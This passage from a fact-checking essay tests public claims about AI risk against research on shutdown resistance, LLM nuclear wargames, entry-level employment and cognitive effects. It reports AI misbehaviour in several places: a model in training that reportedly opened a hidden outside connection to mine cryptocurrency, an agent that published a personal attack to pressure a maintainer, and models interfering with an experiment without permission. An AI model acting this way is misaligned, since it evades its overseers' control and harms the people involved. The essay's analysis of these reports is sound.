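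The tests alone could never support Harris's claim that the problem is "the nature of AI itself". That claim needs a theoretical argument, usually instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any capable agent will try to stay switched on because doing so helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent can have many goals at once, and that some of them, such as respecting what people want, may favour shutting down. He also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which holds that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to get by staying on will reliably try to stop anyone pressing its shutdown button. One assumption is that the agent is indifferent to tampering with the button, apart from the consequences. Developers could try to train a model that is averse to the tampering itself. On this view, resistance is a serious engineering problem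 but not a fixed property of AI, because it depends on what a model's training has led it to prefer.

### Nuclear war games

InsideHook's recap of the March 2026 interview doesn't name the study that supposedly found AI more likely than humans to cause nuclear war. The best candidate is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a widely covered paper published a month earlier by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had AI models play one another in simulated nuclear crises. No humans played, so if this is the study Harris and Maher meant, it can't show how AI compares with people, and Maher's narrower April claim about war games has the same problem.

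Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions.

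King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) made this slightly less clear, because its headline applies the 95% figure to threats, while Payne, quoted later in the article, applies it to actual use. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the top of the scale.

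The same behaviour also sounds worse as a rate per game than as a rate per decision. The 21 games lasted 329 turns, or about 31 decisions per game across both sides. If each decision had an independent 10% chance of nuclear use, about 96% of games would include it. The models' decisions weren't independent, so this doesn't estimate their real rate, but it shows how games that end when one side first succeeds can produce a figure like 95% without constant nuclear strikes.

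The scoring favoured escalation too. After each turn, the side that had taken the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. To the related objection that the scenarios' Cold War framing primed the models to act like Cold War leaders, Payne answers that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently under the same framing. That is a fair answer about priming, and it shows that the rules didn't determine every choice. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against the other models. When a deadline made defeat certain, it used them in every game and won six of eight.

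Other set-ups give calmer results. An article in War on the Rocks describes a simulated border crisis in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states and could set their own agendas. The first two rounds both ended without war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons.

Researchers have made part of the comparison that Harris and Maher wanted. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave human experts and language models the same wargame, a conflict between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions, and the models could be more aggressive than the humans, depending on the model and how the researchers ran the simulation. The game had no nuclear options, so it couldn't compare how readily humans and models use nuclear weapons. The study that included nuclear weapons couldn't either, because it had no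 human players.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how models answer when no score is kept. The researchers gave eight models expert-written scenarios as multiple-choice questions. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ran from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini had the highest rate of use, at 1.9%, but was also the model most likely to choose no escalation.

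When asked the same question five times, a model gave five matching answers on only 43% of the crisis prompts. Several models also refuse to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike, so Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) presents the decision as a move in a board game. A model that launches a strike in the game therefore wouldn't necessarily recommend one to a government.

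Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suspect that models escalate because of the text they are trained on. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, much less has been written about how to back down, and governments exaggerate in public how ready they are to use their weapons. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing a model’s training data.

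Payne's own claim is more careful than the version that reached *Real Time*. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He is concerned that models already advise human strategists and will do so more. The instability that Jensen and colleagues found may be as worrying in an adviser as the aggression, because an official who asks once cannot know that a second try would have produced different advice.

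### Outside the laboratory

Harris responds to the objection that researchers coax models into misbehaving with a case from the Chinese company Alibaba, which he described on Making Sense. By his account, the company's security team noticed strange network activity and traced it to a model still in training, which had opened a hidden connection to the outside world and started mining cryptocurrency. The case meets the objection because nobody had set it up as a test of misbehaviour. Harris also calls it a spontaneous drive for power and resources, but that is one interpretation of an incident he relays second-hand.

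Lynch and colleagues mention an incident closer to blackmail. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code submitted by an autonomous AI agent. The agent, which was not under threat of replacement, then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

The two incidents support Harris on control more than on self-preservation, since neither agent was trying to avoid being switched off, as far as these accounts show. They also suggest that such behaviour can occur without an elaborate script, because no researcher had staged either one. But two anecdotes can't show how often ordinary users would see anything similar.

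### Differences between models

Lynch and colleagues ran the sabotage scenario on 12 models from six developers, which allows a rough check of Harris's claim that the problem is "not about one company". The table shows how often five of those models interfered with the experiment without permission, whether or not they told the team.

| Model | Developer | Runs with unauthorised interference |
|---|---|---|
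| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 3 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 5 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 13 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 of 20 |

Interfering with an experiment is different from resisting shutdown, so this tests Harris's claim only indirectly. All 12 models interfered at least occasionally, which fits the first half of what he told Maher. The wide spread between models, even between two from Google, fits less well with the second half, that the cause is the nature of AI itself. Some of the spread may come from the scenario, which the researchers refined partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Refining it on a different model might put the five in a different order.

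## Jobs, concentrated wealth and mental skills: theory and data

In March 2026, Harris made four linked claims: AI does people's work more cheaply than they can, national income comes from AI instead of labour, five companies hold the wealth, and governments lose their reason to invest in people. Payroll records and economic statistics are relevant to the first two. The claim about five companies is a forecast, and the claim about governments is a theory whose evidence comes from oil states.

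### The intelligence curse

On Making Sense, Harris credited the theory to two essayists, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. He thinks AGI is more than 90% likely to exist within 20 years, and expects the outcome to be locked in one to five years after such systems become cheap, reliable and widely available. Laine's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AGI makes data centres, factories and other capital matter more than people, which weakens society's incentive to care about people. Their joint essay series, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, combines the two arguments.

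Drago and Laine base their argument on the resource curse. A government funded by income tax has a selfish reason to build schools, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax, while a government funded by oil can neglect schools and still collect revenue. They expect income from AI to have the same effect as oil on governments, and also on companies, which now pay and train people because they need their work.

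Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe a large literature arguing that oil makes a state more likely to be autocratic, badly administered, prone to civil war and slow to grow. Prichard, Salardi and Segal found support for the political part of the curse when they repeated earlier tests with better revenue data. But *The Resource Curse*, written after two decades of research, stresses that the curse is conditional. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, asks why Botswana and Norway succeeded while other resource-rich countries did badly.

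Drago and Laine themselves compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014 and had each been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to how threatened the rulers felt, so even a dictator with oil money may spend it on his people if he fears them.

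Voters in a democracy can influence their government more easily, because people who lose their wages keep their votes. They can elect a government that taxes the AI companies and spends the money on them. Rich democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. Norway has saved its oil income in a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend. Harris cites both as models for an "intelligence dividend", so he regards the curse as avoidable.

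Drago and Laine reply that Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and that few countries are like it. Their point is a serious warning for weak states but a poor argument about the United States, which was also a democracy before it had AI. Their better reply is that a country that taxes AI heavily to support its citizens may fall behind one that doesn't. They also fear that surveillance and cheap drones will make revolt hopeless, which would remove the pressure that Eibl and Hertog think worked in Oman.

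The theory can be tested against government revenue. Drago and Laine say the curse will be taking hold when ordinary countries' revenue looks more like that of the oil states. By then, it might be too late to do much about it. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

### Would five companies hold the wealth?

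Harris explained the concentration of wealth on Nate Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification. He said businesses fire their staff and pay "five or six AI companies" for the same work, so money that used to circulate through wages goes to those companies. On Making Sense, he added that the AI companies have taken on too much debt to repay it from $20 subscriptions or advertising. In his view, only replacing all human labour, a market he put at $50 trillion, would bring in enough.

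That may be what investors hope for, but companies may not earn the money they borrowed against. To keep the wealth, the five would have to charge far more than their models cost to run. The race Harris describes makes this harder, because rivals with similar models undercut each other and their customers keep much of the gain. A single winner could charge more, as could a few companies that agreed not to compete. Even then, Drago and Laine think some of the wealth will go to landlords and energy companies, since AI needs land and power.

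Harris thinks AI could cause a political crisis without automating all work. He told Hagens that about 20% unemployment led to the French Revolution, and on Making Sense he gave the same figure for the rise of Nazi Germany. Neither example establishes a threshold, since the United States also had unemployment of around 20% in the 1930s and remained a democracy.

### Entry-level jobs

Harris has cited a 13% fall in entry-level work. In an episode of The Great Simplification recorded about two weeks before his March interview with Maher, he gave the figure as "16% job loss" and said that researchers could attribute it to AI "with high confidence". Both numbers come from a Stanford study that its economists keep updating, but he misstated what they measure.

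Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups therefore fell by about 19% relative to the others.

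The 13% was an earlier estimate of this kind of gap, using data to July 2025 and adjusting for changes that affected each firm as a whole. It measures how far young workers in exposed jobs fell behind those in less exposed jobs, not the share of entry-level jobs that disappeared. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2% up to June 2026. In the version with the 16% figure, Brynjolfsson and colleagues called their evidence "consistent with" an effect of AI, and they now say outright that it isn't a causal estimate.

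The size of the gap depends a great deal on the comparison.

| Comparison for workers aged 22 to 25 | Change since 2022, up to | Exposed jobs behind by |
|---|---|---|
| More against less exposed jobs, adjusted for each firm | July 2025 | 13% |
| The same | September 2025 | 16% |
| More against less exposed jobs, unadjusted | July 2025 | 15% |
| The same | June 2026 | 19% |
| Most against least exposed fifth | June 2026 | 18 points |
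| The same, allowing for education | June 2026 | 9 points |
| Most against least exposed fifth, payroll data | 2024 | 13 points |
| The same, national survey | 2024 | 2 points |

The last row fits Harris's warning least well. In the Census Bureau's large national survey, the gap was about a sixth as large as in the payroll data, and too small to distinguish from zero. The payroll sample has too many large firms and too many AI-exposed occupations to represent the whole economy. The education result is harder to interpret. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates, or AI may be replacing the knowledge people learn at college. If AI is replacing that knowledge, adjusting for education hides part of its effect.

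Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, blame interest rates instead. Both are economists at Google, which has a stake in the answer, but their argument about timing is good. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, when the Federal Reserve started raising rates, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Almost half of the fall among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, too soon for most companies to have reorganised around a chatbot.

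They also point out that a general hiring freeze can look specific to young workers, because it automatically shrinks the youngest group. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year, it loses a quarter of its 22- to 25-year-olds, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every older group stays the same size.

In reply, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, argued that interest rates affect overall employment but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. Their August revision supports this, because adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap, though they admit that the measure of sensitivity may suit factories and building sites better than offices. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.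 "Whatever it is, it's not going away," Brynjolfsson told Fortune's Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*. Interest rates may well have started the decline, but they don't explain its last two years well.

The most direct evidence that AI caused the decline is that it was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. The decline came from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. Drago and Laine predict that automation will begin with entry-level hiring freezes and then move up through layoffs. The data fit the first part of that prediction, but experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment across the whole payroll sample grew by about 6%.

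In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026, when a new class was looking for work, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held even when they counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching. This is consistent with the Stanford result, because a graduate who can't become a junior programmer may take a job that AI affects less. But it shows that fewer openings in some occupations had not yet led to mass unemployment, even among the people most at risk.

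### Output without workers

Harris's argument depends on AI producing what people used to produce, but the evidence that AI increases output is weaker than the evidence that it increases activity. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) describes a study of programmers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. With AI, coding activity rose by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't keep pace.

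This can happen if, for example, writing code is 36% of the work behind a release and AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast. The work per release then falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was, which allows 30% more releases. If AI wrote the code instantly, releases would still rise by only 56%, because people would still do the other 64% of the work at their old speed. The 36% is chosen to fit, but in general, if AI does a share *s* of the work instantly, the same people can produce at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as much.

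The effect on the whole economy is smaller still. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. Even these figures mostly measure spending on AI rather than work done by AI, and some of that spending pays construction workers. He found the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". This is very far from an economy in which all of GDP comes from AI and none from labour.

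Yet small effects now don't rule out large ones later. In the formula, automating half the work can double output, automating 90% can multiply it by ten, and automating 99% by a hundred. Until the last tasks are automated, employers still need people to do them, and may even pay those workers more. If AI then learns those tasks too, the need for workers could disappear quickly after years of small measured effects.

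The main disagreement is whether AI will learn them, and payroll data from 2026 can't settle it. Harris argues that earlier machines are a poor guide, because a tractor didn't automate finance, marketing and programming at the same time. That is a good reason to distrust simple reassurance from history, but it doesn't show that AI will do every job. Economists also disagree about AI's nearer-term effects. Lichtenberg reports that Brynjolfsson expects far larger productivity gains than Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, does, and has a ten-year bet on productivity with the economist Robert Gordon.

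### Do brains atrophy?

In August 2025, Maher worried that some people's brains would atrophy. An experiment on essay writing had drawn wide publicity shortly before. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT divided 54 people from universities around Boston into three groups of 18. One group wrote with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no help. Each person wrote three essays over three sessions while electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely different parts of the brain coordinate their activity. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members couldn't correctly quote from the essay they had just handed in, compared with two in each of the other groups.

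This shows that people engage less with an essay when a chatbot helps to write it. It doesn't show atrophy, because the participants were using the chatbot when their brain activity was measured. A fourth session came closer to testing for a lasting effect, because people who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it. Their brain connectivity was weaker than that of people who had written unaided from the start. But the ChatGPT group had only nine people, and they had had less practice at writing unaided. Kosmyna's team asked journalists not to describe the findings as "brain rot" or damage.

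Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a much larger trial for *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but in a later exam without AI, the students who had used it scored 17% lower than the book group. Students with the hint-giving version did far better than the book group in practice and about as well in the exam. The harm therefore came from how the students used AI, and the teacher-designed hints largely removed it.

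Adults can have the same trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz immediately afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and wasn't significantly faster. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code. The study was Anthropic's research, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result. If the result holds in real jobs, it makes the hiring data more worrying, because the Stanford economists suspect that knowledge gained through practice protects experienced workers.

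Students and programmers in these trials failed to gain a skill, whereas atrophy means losing one. The closest evidence for loss comes from Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in workload or in the patients could explain some of the drop. Maher's fear is plausible for a particular skill that someone stops practising, but none of these studies found a general decline in the ability to think.
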